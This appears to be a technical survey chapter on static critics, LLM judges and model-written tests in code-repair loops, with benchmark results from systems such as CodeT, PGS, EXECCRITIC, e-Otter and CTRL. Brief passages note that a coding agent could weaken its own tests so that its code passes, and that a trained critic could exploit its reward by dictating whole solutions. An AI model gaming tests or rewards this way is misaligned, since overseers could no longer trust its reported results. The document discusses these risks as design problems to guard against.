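A critic can also compare two drafts, for example to decide whether a revision is better than the original. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on contest problems, using programs written by strong models of the time. The judge saw one program that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had to pick the correct one without running either, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

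The best of the 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 82.0% of the time. Judges that did not reason at length before answering mostly scored below 60%. Changing the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points, so a harness that relies on such comparisons should run each in both orders. The published version, *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), adds that variable names and misleading comments also affect the verdict.

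The judges did better when they compared two programs than when they scored each one separately. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the judges rate each program from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. But a comparison can't show when to stop repairing the code, because the better of two drafts may still be wrong.

The judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. In a stricter test, a judge got credit only if it preferred a correct program to every incorrect one drawn for the same problem. The best judge succeeded in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs and 44% when Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Jiang and colleagues suspect that style and formatting influence the judges. A stronger coder may also make subtler mistakes, and a critic may miss the same things the coder missed.

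### When one model reviews another's draft

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how static review affects the final program. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write one draft for each of 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but no test results or traces, and it could not run anything. It had to return a complete program, either the draft or a revised version, so the same model critiqued and revised in a single step.

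| Coder | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 (89.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 (82.8%) |

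Both reviewers improved GPT-5.5's drafts. Claude's drafts did not improve when Claude reviewed them, and lost 8.6 percentage points when GPT-5.5 did. Both gains and the loss were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the loss only narrowly (p = 0.046).

Much of the difference comes from the share of drafts that were wrong to begin with. If GPT-5.5 had repaired wrong drafts and broken correct ones at the same rates on Claude's drafts as on its own, it would have repaired about 6 and broken about 8. That would have been a net loss of one or two programs, compared with a net gain of 15 on its own drafts. The actual net loss was 10 because GPT-5.5 repaired fewer of Claude's errors, which may have been harder to fix, and broke 12% of the correct drafts instead of 7%.

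Xiang and colleagues read some of the programs and noticed that in harmful reviews, the critic tended to replace a working design. In one case, GPT-5.5 discarded a correct method for finding medians in a moving window and wrote a new one that failed the hidden tests. In helpful reviews, the critic more often repaired one detail and left the rest alone. The researchers did not count rewrites, so these are impressions from selected cases. The prompt may have encouraged rewriting, because it included instructions to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing.

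The gain from 71.6% to 89.7% is easy to overrate because Claude solved 91.4% of the problems when it wrote the programs itself. GPT-5.5's draft plus Claude's review did slightly worse than Claude alone and cost about twice as much. Claude may have solved many of the problems afresh while reviewing. At least one fix had nothing to do with reasoning, since Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program.

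GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts is better evidence that reading a draft helps. The reviewed programs passed 84.5% of the time, compared with an expected 71.6% for fresh programs from the same model.

The study covers only one pair of models, and newer ones from both companies were already in use when Farrag ran the replication four months later, so the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.5 has little lasting value. The effect of the starting pass rate should hold for longer because it follows from the arithmetic.

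### Missing behaviour in larger patches

Patches to real projects are harder for a static critic to judge because they change a few lines of a large codebase, and the fault may be something they leave out. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to resolve issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' official tests, 76 of those because some required behaviour was missing.

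In one issue, a database option in the web framework Django was supposed to accept only True or False. The agent added a check that the value was one of the two and wrote a test for it. The check still lets the number 1 through, even though the patch looks complete, because Python treats 1 as equal to True.

Guo and colleagues gave several older models only the issue and the patch. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, accepted all nine patches with missing behaviour. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of defects. Farrag's models missed about 1% of buggy programs, but they were newer, and each had to check only one short function against its requirement.

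The reviewers did much better when told what to look for. Guo and colleagues deleted one branch from each of 15 correct patches and named the missing behaviour in the prompt. Naming it raised GPT-4.1's catch rate from 53% to 100% and Llama's from 7% to 100%, so confirming an omission was evidently much easier than finding one. A critic that cannot see the held-out answers does not get this hint, and unchecked lists of possible omissions made the reviewers too quick to reject patches. Given such a list, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the faulty patches in the main comparison but also rejected 62% of the acceptable ones.

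People also find patches hard to judge. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), human raters agreed unanimously on only 70.4% of 115 patches. Where they were unanimous, a model using a grading guide that experts had refined for each bug agreed well with them, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Over all the patches, its kappa was 0.57.

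### Critics that have the answer

Some studies give the critic information that a blind critic wouldn't have. Yadavally and colleagues (2025) used critics that read the reference tests and predicted their outcomes without running them, and Guo and colleagues note that such critics can work without execution in some settings. But the tests contain the correct outputs, so the critic isn't blind even though the code never runs. Dai and colleagues' expert reviewer had a similar advantage because it could read the correct program.

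Guo and colleagues also showed six reviewers the overall result of the official tests. On 122 patches not used to design the prompts, five of the six caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer acceptable ones than with the unchecked summary. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged every patch correctly.

These perfect scores don't measure how well either model reads code, because the official tests also decided which patches counted as correct. A reviewer could score 100% by copying the test results. Guo and colleagues call the experiment an upper-bound diagnostic. It measures whether a model can recognise decisive evidence and act on it. A critic needs this skill, but it is much easier than finding the evidence.

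Some reviewers made mistakes even when they were given the test results. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches although its prompt included official results showing that they had passed. The prompt also contained unchecked warnings, which may have distracted it. In another set of patches, Llama sometimes wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence it was given showed that they had passed. Farrag cites a study by Zhan and colleagues (2026) in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts. Guo and colleagues recommend that software apply a clear test result directly, without asking a small model to interpret it.

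They also built a review system that had no access to the official tests. It used automatic code checks and newly written tests, and sent Llama any patch these could not settle. On 121 of the same patches, the system caught 76% of the faulty ones but wrongly rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections. It had rejected none of the acceptable patches when it had the official test results, so most of the gap comes from missing evidence.

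## Tests written by a model as extra evidence

Neither reference example exposes the missing None branch in the second draft of the second-largest function. A model can write more tests to look for bugs like this. It reads the specification, invents an input such as [7] and predicts the correct output. The harness then runs the draft on the new input and passes the result to the critic. This counts as a visible test. Even if [7] is also a held-out input, the critic still hasn't seen the held-out answer, because the model chose the input itself and derived the expected output from the specification.

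The expected output in a model-written test may be wrong because it is the model's own guess, whereas reference examples come from whoever set the task. Predicting an output can be as hard as writing the program. A wrong guess can lead the loop to reject correct code or accept wrong code.

### Good inputs, unreliable outputs

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests for each problem and checked the tests against the benchmarks' solutions. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct. But a single wrong expected output can fail a correct program, and only 59.2% of GPT-4o's test suites had none.

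Such mistakes, like those in a critic's own verdicts, do the most harm when most drafts are correct. GPT-4o's first drafts were correct 92% of the time. If flawed suites were equally common for correct and wrong drafts, the tests would reject about 38 correct drafts and at most 8 wrong ones out of every 100. Chen, Tao and colleagues did find that on HumanEval and MBPP, a draft that failed the model's tests was more likely to be correct than wrong.

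Repairing code with model-written tests often made it worse. After two rounds of repair using full details of the failed tests, GPT-4o's score on HumanEval+ fell from 87.8% to 85.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 89.0% to 79.3%. When the feedback came from the benchmark's own tests instead, Claude's score rose to 94.5%. On LiveCodeBench, where more first drafts were wrong, the model-written tests raised GPT-4o's score by 2 points but lowered Claude's by 6.5.

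The models did better when they saw only the invented inputs and a trace of the values the program computed, without expected outputs or verdicts. In this setting, GPT-4o's score on HumanEval+ rose slightly to 88.4%, and Claude's fell only to 87.2%. An invented input can therefore be useful even when its expected output is not trusted.

These models date from 2024, but small models still have the same problem. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) counted only inputs on which all of a benchmark's accepted solutions agreed. On those inputs, Qwen3.5-9B predicted the agreed output just 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

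### When code and test share a mistake

Suppose the test writer overlooks the words "or None if there isn't one", assumes that a one-item list is invalid, and writes a test that expects an error for [7]. The second draft passes because it crashes on [7]. The third draft correctly returns None and fails, and a coder that trusted the test would remove the None branch. More tests from the same writer wouldn't help, because a test for [2, 2] would probably expect an error too. The finished program would pass every visible test, and the tests would look thorough because they included short lists.

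The test writer is more likely to make this mistake if it has the draft, because it can work out that the code raises an error on [7] and record that as the intended behaviour. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code often copied its faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) found that this reduced fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

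A better model can still be misled by buggy code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that wrote a larger number of effective tests when shown correct code also tended to write a larger number of misguided tests when shown buggy code (r = 0.90). Some of that could reflect how many tests each model wrote, but the correlation was still 0.72 between the proportions of effective and misguided tests.

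Coding agents usually write their own tests while they work on a patch, but these tests seem to make little difference to whether they solve the task. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files in 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 created them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Prompting four models to write more or fewer test files changed the number of solved tasks by at most 13, which was not statistically significant. The test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, so the agents may have used the tests mainly to see what the code was doing.

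### Ranking programs and tests by agreement

An early way to use unreliable tests was to write many programs and many tests and look for agreement between them. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had one model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. The harness ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. It scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they passed, then submitted a program from the highest-scoring group. With the strongest Codex model of the time, this raised pass@1 from 47.0% to 65.8%.

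The method assumes that wrong programs are wrong in different ways, so they rarely form a large group. Suppose a model writes ten programs and eight tests for the second-largest task. Six of the programs lack the None branch, and four are correct. All ten pass the five tests on ordinary lists. Of the other three tests, one expects None for [7], one expects an error for [7], and one expects an error for [2, 2]. The six wrong programs pass seven tests and score 6 × 7 = 42, while the four correct ones pass six and score 4 × 6 = 24, so the harness submits a wrong program. If all three tests on short lists had expected None, the correct group would have won by 32 to 30.

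A similar case occurred in the CodeT experiments. One HumanEval problem asks for a list to be sorted in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. Four programs added up the entire list instead of just the first and last values. They passed 138 tests and scored 552 (4 × 138), beating three correct programs that passed 158 tests and scored 474 (3 × 158). On 53 of the 164 problems, one of the weaker models wrote at least one correct program, but CodeT's top group contained none. Chen, Zhang and colleagues blamed most of these failures on the model's misunderstanding of the problem.

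Later systems changed how the agreement is used. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores each program by the scores of the tests it passes, and each test by the programs that pass it. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement to discard bad tests instead of bad programs. Neither change helps when most of the programs and tests share a misreading of the task.

### Checking a property instead of an exact output

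A test can also check a property of the output without predicting its exact value. For the second-largest task, it could check that exactly one distinct value in the list is larger than the result. The first draft returns 9 for [9, 8, 9], and no value in that list is larger than 9, so the check fails without anyone needing to work out that the answer is 8.

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Property-Generated Solver, first released in June 2025, which builds a repair loop on such checks. One model, the coder, writes the program. A second model, the tester, proposes five properties, turns them into code and generates 64 inputs. The harness discards any property that a public test contradicts, then inserts the remaining checks into the program and runs it. If several inputs violate a property, the coder receives the shortest one, along with the program's output and the violated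 property. The coder gets up to five repair attempts.

Model-written tests work as extra evidence because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63 but wrote a check that separated correct from incorrect programs for 87. Discarding checks that contradicted the public tests raised the number of problems with a valid check to 93. On the 34 hardest problems, the model solved 11, and 30 had a valid check after this filtering.

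On the full benchmark, the loop raised the same model's score from 64.4% to 76.5%, compared with 72.5% for Self-Debug. He and colleagues added the components one at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Version of the loop | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test feedback | 64.4% |
| Shortest failing input | 67.2% |
| Properties added | 68.5% |
| Properties filtered by the public tests | 71.6% |
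| Repeated repair | 76.5% |

Unfiltered properties added only 1.3 points, while filtering them added 3.1, so a few trusted examples can make a model's own checks much more reliable. The first gain in the table is less certain. The 64.4% score matches the model's score with no repair, so it is unclear what the first version of the loop contributed.

Filtering can catch only the mistakes that the public tests expose. In the running example, a tester might propose that the result is always a number from the list. Both reference examples satisfy this property, so it would pass the filter, and the correct third draft would then fail it by returning None.

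### A test writer that never sees the patch

In *TDD-Agent*, a system from August 2026, one agent revises both the code and the tests after a failure. This lets it correct a bad test, but it could also weaken a good test so that its code passes. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using separate agents for the code and the tests. It fixes bugs in existing projects and uses a test in place of the critic's written comments.

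The test agent receives the bug report and the buggy code but never sees a proposed patch. It writes a test, the command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour the test should check, with supporting evidence from the report, documentation or existing tests. The harness runs the test on a clean copy of the buggy code, where it must fail because of the program's behaviour, not a problem such as a missing library. The test agent has five attempts to produce such a test, and the harness freezes the first one that qualifies.

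The repair agent, which acts as the coder, writes its first patch from the bug report and the code alone. The harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project, runs the frozen test and returns the output. The repair agent can't read or change the test. It gets up to five revisions, and the loop ends as soon as a patch passes. It may also submit a patch that fails the test if it thinks the test is wrong. The official tests run only after submission, and neither agent sees the results. If no test qualifies, the first patch goes straight to the official tests and still counts in the score.

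In one Django issue, the first patch checked the type of an argument only when the argument was non-empty, so it did not check an empty list. The frozen test required an error for an empty list, and the repair agent corrected the condition after the test failed.

Requiring a test to fail on the buggy code filters out some bad tests. Suppose the buggy code is the second draft of the second-largest function. A test that expects an error for [7] would pass on that draft, so the harness would reject the test. But a test that expects 7 for [7] would fail on the draft and meet the requirement, even though the correct answer is None. The requirement is also much less useful when the coder is writing a new function, because almost any test fails before the function exists.

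### Weak tests and strong tests

Tao and colleagues compared tests from different sources on SWE-bench Verified, whose official tests are imperfect. Both agents used the same base model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. In the table, a test is valid if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the project's own fix, which neither agent saw.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Solved by untrained repair agent | Solved by trained repair agent |
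|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

With the same untrained repair agent, weak tests lowered the share of solved tasks from 61.2% without tests to 57.3%, and strong tests raised it to 65.3%. The loss almost certainly came from weak tests rejecting correct patches. A wrong patch that passes a bad test is submitted unchanged, as it would be without a test, so the score can fall below the no-test result only if the agent breaks correct patches. The agent was free to ignore bad tests but evidently didn't do so often enough.

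Replacing the trained Qwen's tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's increased the share of valid tests by 25.6 points but the share of solved tasks by only about 1 point. One likely reason is that each test targets a single behaviour, while a fix may need to get several right. When GPT-5.6 both repaired the code and wrote the tests, its score rose from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Feedback from the official tests would have raised the Pro score to 73.4%. A typical Pro task has three official tests for the new behaviour, compared with one in Verified. Tao and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the smaller gain on Pro, but they did not isolate it from other differences between the benchmarks.

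The best all-Qwen result, 72.6%, is 11.4 points above the original 61.2%. Training the repair agent added 7.1 points without any test, and feedback from the trained test agent added the other 4.3. The full system also uses more computation, because it writes tests and revises patches. Revisions averaged only 13 extra turns in the 120 runs that needed them, but the test agent may use up to 60 turns per issue. The results don't show whether using the same amount of computation to generate extra patches would have worked as well.

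Tao and colleagues also stress that separating the agents doesn't make their errors statistically independent. Suppose each agent misreads 20% of bug reports. If their errors were independent, both would misread 4% of reports. If the same reports confused both agents, that figure could be as high as 20%. The two Qwen agents share a base model and read the same report, so some overlap is likely. Separation stops the test agent from copying a fault in the patch, and freezing the test stops the repair agent from changing it to suit the patch, but neither prevents both agents from making the same mistake.

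### Training the test writer

The untrained Qwen model wrote valid tests for only 22.2% of the tasks. Tao and colleagues first trained it to imitate 5,000 examples from a stronger model, which raised this to 39.6%. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts with higher rewards. The harness can score a test by running it, which it can't do with a written comment. The reward depended on what happened when it ran each test:

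| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Passes on the buggy code or fails on the correct fix | 0 |
| Valid test, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Valid test, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Valid test, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Balanced accuracy measures how well the test sorts up to eight other patches for the same bug, which the official tests have already labelled correct or incorrect. It is the average of the share of correct patches that pass and the share of incorrect patches that fail. If three of four correct patches pass and all four incorrect ones fail, balanced accuracy is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875, and the reward is 0.5. A test that every patch passes has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a reward of 0.2. The reward therefore discourages both tests that are too lenient and tests that reject correct patches written in an unexpected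 way.

This stage raised the share of valid tests to 62.2%. It was much less effective without the imitation stage, probably because the untrained model got the same low reward on most attempts and had little to learn from. The reward uses ground truth, but only for training issues from a separate dataset, and the test agent never receives the correct fixes or the labels. The agent was trained only on Python, and it wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks but only 2.4% of Java tasks.

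### A critic for the tests

A critic can also review a test before the loop relies on it. In August 2025, researchers at IBM released e-Otter, which writes a test from a bug report before any fix exists. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* that a new test should fail on the old code but may fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a misspelled function name. The critic uses the bug report and the test's output to check whether the failure matches the reported bug. If it doesn't, the critic identifies the suspicious line, quotes the relevant part of the report and lists any functions the test writer should read. The writer then tries again, up to ten times.

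With GPT-4o, this process raised the share of valid tests from 31.4% to 37.2% on 449 issues. Without the critic, the share was 29.4%, a relative drop of 21% and the largest from removing any single component. But the version without the critic also had only one repair attempt, because the critic decides when to continue, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the critic's advice from that of extra attempts. The 29.4% is also lower than the 31.4% before any repair, which suggests that the critic helps partly by keeping valid tests unchanged.

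The critic made many mistakes. Among the 449 tests before repair, it approved 127 of the 141 valid ones but also 49 of the 308 invalid ones. It also wrongly rejected 29% of the tests written by the projects' developers.

An extended version, e-Otter++, writes ten tests and chooses among them, preferring those that fail on the old code and pass on at least one of five trial patches written by a model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this raised the share of valid tests from 47.4% to 63.0%, even though the patches were often wrong. The method reverses CodeT's idea and has the same weakness, since a wrong test can be chosen because a wrong patch passes it.

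Ahmed and colleagues also used the generated tests to filter patches from leading coding agents. For the top-ranked agent, filtering raised the share of patches that were correct from 74.2% to 78.8%, but it also removed 27% of the correct patches.

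## Training a critic on test results it never reads

A critic can learn from hidden tests that never enter its prompt. During training, the harness runs programs on these tests and uses the results to adjust the critic's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Suppose the second-largest task is a training problem and the critic reviews the second draft, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, twice. One review approves the draft, and the other points out that the specification sometimes requires None. The coder revises the draft separately for each review, and only the revision based on the other review, the one that mentions None, passes a hidden test on [7]. Training then makes reviews like that one more likely. The critic may get better at checking specifications for special cases without ever reading the correct output for [7].

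Training a critic on test results is fair only if the training and evaluation tasks don't overlap. The weights carry information from the training answers, so the critic is no longer blind on a task it was trained on. Keeping the two sets apart takes care because the same contest problem can appear in several collections. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, removed 47 training problems that also appeared in their benchmarks. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, removed problems whose descriptions shared too much text with a benchmark problem, along with problems that had near-duplicate function signatures. Text matching can still miss a reworded problem.

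### From predicting results to writing advice

To train CodeRL's critic in 2022, Le and colleagues ran sampled programs on the tests for 5,000 training problems and labelled each program with one of four outcomes: compile error, runtime error, failed test or all tests passed. The critic read the problem description D and the program W and gave each outcome a probability. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

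L = −log p(u | W, D),

where u is the outcome that actually occurred. If the critic gives the true outcome a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30.

Le and colleagues used these predictions mainly to train the coder. The four outcomes were worth −1, −0.6, −0.3 and +1. From each sampled program's value, they subtracted the value of the program the coder would write by always choosing its most likely next token (a short fragment of text). A program that ran but failed a test (−0.3) therefore scored +0.3 if the comparison program crashed (−0.6). The critic then divided the credit or blame among the tokens, giving more to those at which it already considered the eventual outcome likely. Giving every token an equal share worked less well.

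A predicted outcome doesn't show the coder what to change. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's CriticGPT to comment on quoted lines of code, using human ratings instead of test results. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, described each bug and rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT saw only the question and the code. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that the second model scored highly. Raters agreed with each other more often when they knew which bug to look for, and critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

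On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. Every program in that comparison had a flaw that an earlier rater had found, so the comparison doesn't measure how the critic treats correct code. CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the human reviewers. Critiques that made more claims tended to catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

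In a more direct test of usefulness, contractors saw two programs for a hard contest problem, one correct and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running either. A single critique of each program, written by an early version of the critic, did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic had too little computation for the task, because they had sampled many programs to find a correct one but only one critique of each program.

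### Rewarding the revision

Xie and colleagues replaced human ratings with a check on whether the advice works. In their system, CTRL, the critic reads a problem x and a draft y′ and writes a critique c. A fixed coder uses the critique to write a revision y, and the reward R(y) is 1 if the revision passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the critic's weights θ to maximise the average reward:

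J(θ) = E[R(y)], with c drawn from Q_θ(c | x, y′) and y drawn from π(y | x, y′, c).

Here Q_θ is the critic and π is the coder, whose weights stay the same.

One reward is weak evidence about a critique, because the coder might have repaired the draft anyway. The critic therefore writes eight critiques of the same draft, and training compares the results:

A_i = (R(y_i) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight revisions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful critiques get a score of +1.73, which makes similar critiques more likely, and the other six get −0.58. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the critic learns nothing from that draft.

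Before this stage, the critic learned from critiques written with access to the test results. The harness ran each training draft and gave the model a hint, such as a failing input with its expected and actual outputs. Xie and colleagues then deleted the hint and trained the critic to reproduce the critique without it. This made the critic better at recognising wrong programs but also more likely to break correct ones. Perhaps it had learned to describe faults with a confidence that was justified only when the hint was available.

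The table shows one round of review on CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the drafts, 7.88% of which were correct.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Wrong to right, share of all problems | Right to wrong, share of all problems | Repair rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 2.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% | 5.3% | 26% |
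| CTRL, imitation only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 3.8% | 38% |
| CTRL, fully trained | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 5.1% | 11% |

The paper defines its two measures of change as shares of the initially wrong and initially correct drafts, but the published figures add up only if they are shares of all problems (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). The last two columns convert them to repair and regression rates. The regression rates are based on a small number of programs because few drafts were correct at the start.

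The fully trained critic repaired about as many drafts as GPT-4o and broke fewer than half as many as GPT-4o did. It also matched the 11.76% that the untrained Qwen model scored when it could read the unit-test results. Five rounds of review raised the score to 16.24%. One round produced smaller gains on LiveCodeBench, from 30.54% to 33.21%, and on MBPP+, from 77.83% to 78.84%.

Some of the benefit carried over to a coder that the critic had not trained with. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, one round with the trained critic raised the CodeContests score from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored 33.39% with the trained critic and 35.36% with the untrained one.

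CTRL's critic also prompted larger rewrites than self-critique did. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the first drafts. The reward is the same for a one-line repair and a complete replacement, so training does not favor the smaller change.

### Training on verdicts, rankings and failure types

CTRL's reward depends partly on the coder, which may misapply good advice. ExecuCritic, a different system from the similarly named one that trains a test writer, compares the critic's own output with the test results. The coder writes eight programs for each training problem, and the critic gives each one a short diagnosis and a score s, its estimate of the chance that the program passes. With the settings Cao and He used, the critic's loss is

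L = −log p(v) + 0.5 × max(0, 0.2 − (s⁺ − s⁻)) − 0.2 × log p(z),

with each term averaged over the programs or pairs it applies to. The first term is CodeRL's loss reduced to two outcomes, with v as the actual pass or fail. The second compares a passing program's score, s⁺, with a failing program's score, s⁻, on the same problem. Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 add a penalty of 0.05, while scores of 0.8 and 0.5 add none, so the critic can't do well by giving every program nearly the same score.

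The third term applies only to failed programs and trains the critic to name the type of failure, z. The seven types include timeouts, runtime exceptions and failed assertions. For the second draft of the second-largest function, the target would be "runtime exception", which doesn't identify the missing None branch.

The same eight programs also train the coder. Each gets a score A from its test result, calculated as in CTRL, and the critic adds a second term:

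Ã = A + 0.5 × ρ × S.

S is the critic's score for the program relative to the other seven, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results. If the scores are unrelated to the results, ρ is close to zero and the coder learns almost entirely from the tests. If all eight programs fail, ρ is undefined, so the formula can't give extra credit to the program that came closest to passing.

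With Qwen3-8B, ExecuCritic averaged 48.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for a coder trained on test results but without a critic. The average fell to 46.3% without the ranking term, 46.7% without the failure-type term and 46.0% with ρ fixed at 1.

It is unclear how much of the 48.3% a loop that can't run the hidden tests could achieve. After training, the critic ranks eight new programs and the harness runs the top three. If none passes, the critic's comments go back to the coder for another round. Cao and He define a test run as a run on the hidden tests and don't name a separate visible set for this loop. If the loop used the hidden tests, it had oracle stopping, meaning that it stopped when a program passed the hidden tests.

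One model can also learn both to write code and to judge it. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed ordinary coding problems with tasks that rewarded correct judgements of existing programs. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points above a model trained only on coding problems. Training only on judgements gave worse results than training only on coding.

### When the critic dictates the solution

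CTRL's critic could get full reward by writing the whole program in its comment, as long as the coder copied it and the tests passed. The critic would then be a second coder, and it would be fair to compare this setup with having the critic write the program from the start. Xie and colleagues instructed the critic not to provide direct solutions and limited the length of its responses, but the reward doesn't penalize it for giving the solution. ExecuCritic's critic loss avoids this loophole because it doesn't depend on the revised program.

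Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to give only strategic advice. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads what a larger coding agent has done and points out problems such as a repeated command or an unsupported assumption. Its instructions forbid code and exact commands. The training doesn't reward test results at all. The critic first imitates Claude Opus 4.6, then writes ten critiques at each point, from which Claude picks the best and worst. The loss for this second stage is

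L = −log σ(β × [log(π(f⁺)/π₀(f⁺)) − log(π(f⁻)/π₀(f⁻))]),

where f⁺ and f⁻ are the better and worse critiques, and π and π₀ are the critic's current probabilities and those from before the stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly each comparison counts. The loss falls as the better critique becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

Agents readily copy code from a critic that gives detailed advice. Gandhi and colleagues used Claude as the critic on 50 tasks and let it give such advice. In 23 of them, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came directly from Claude's comments. When Claude gave only strategic advice, this happened once. The agent also solved more tasks with detailed advice, 32 compared with 22, so limiting the critic to strategic advice means fewer tasks are solved when the critic is stronger than the agent.

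The argument for steering an agent with strategic advice is that a small critic can't reliably write the code itself. The evidence is weak. Compared with eight-billion-parameter critics trained on detailed advice, those trained on strategic advice helped one agent solve six more tasks out of 500 and another solve three more, which could easily be chance.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best-performing trained critic for each of six agents raised the share of solved tasks by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. These gains may be slightly too high, because Gandhi and colleagues tried two review frequencies and reported the better result. The largest gain, from 21.6% to 37.6% with GLM-4.7-Flash, also seems to come in large part from finishing on time. Without a critic, this agent submitted a patch within its 150 steps in only 36% of runs. With the trained critic and reminders after step 100 to submit,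 it did so in 83%. Even an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic raised the share of solved tasks to 29.8%.

The training issues differed from the benchmark issues but came from the same software projects, so the critic may have learned some patterns specific to those projects. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, an 8-billion-parameter critic raised two agents' scores by 2 points each.

### When the training tests are weak

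Test results can also reward bad advice. Suppose the hidden tests for the second-largest task include only lists with at least two distinct values. The second draft passes them all without the branch that returns None, so a critique that approves it gets the same reward as one that leads to the branch being added. If a faulty test expects an error for [7], training discourages the correct advice to return None.

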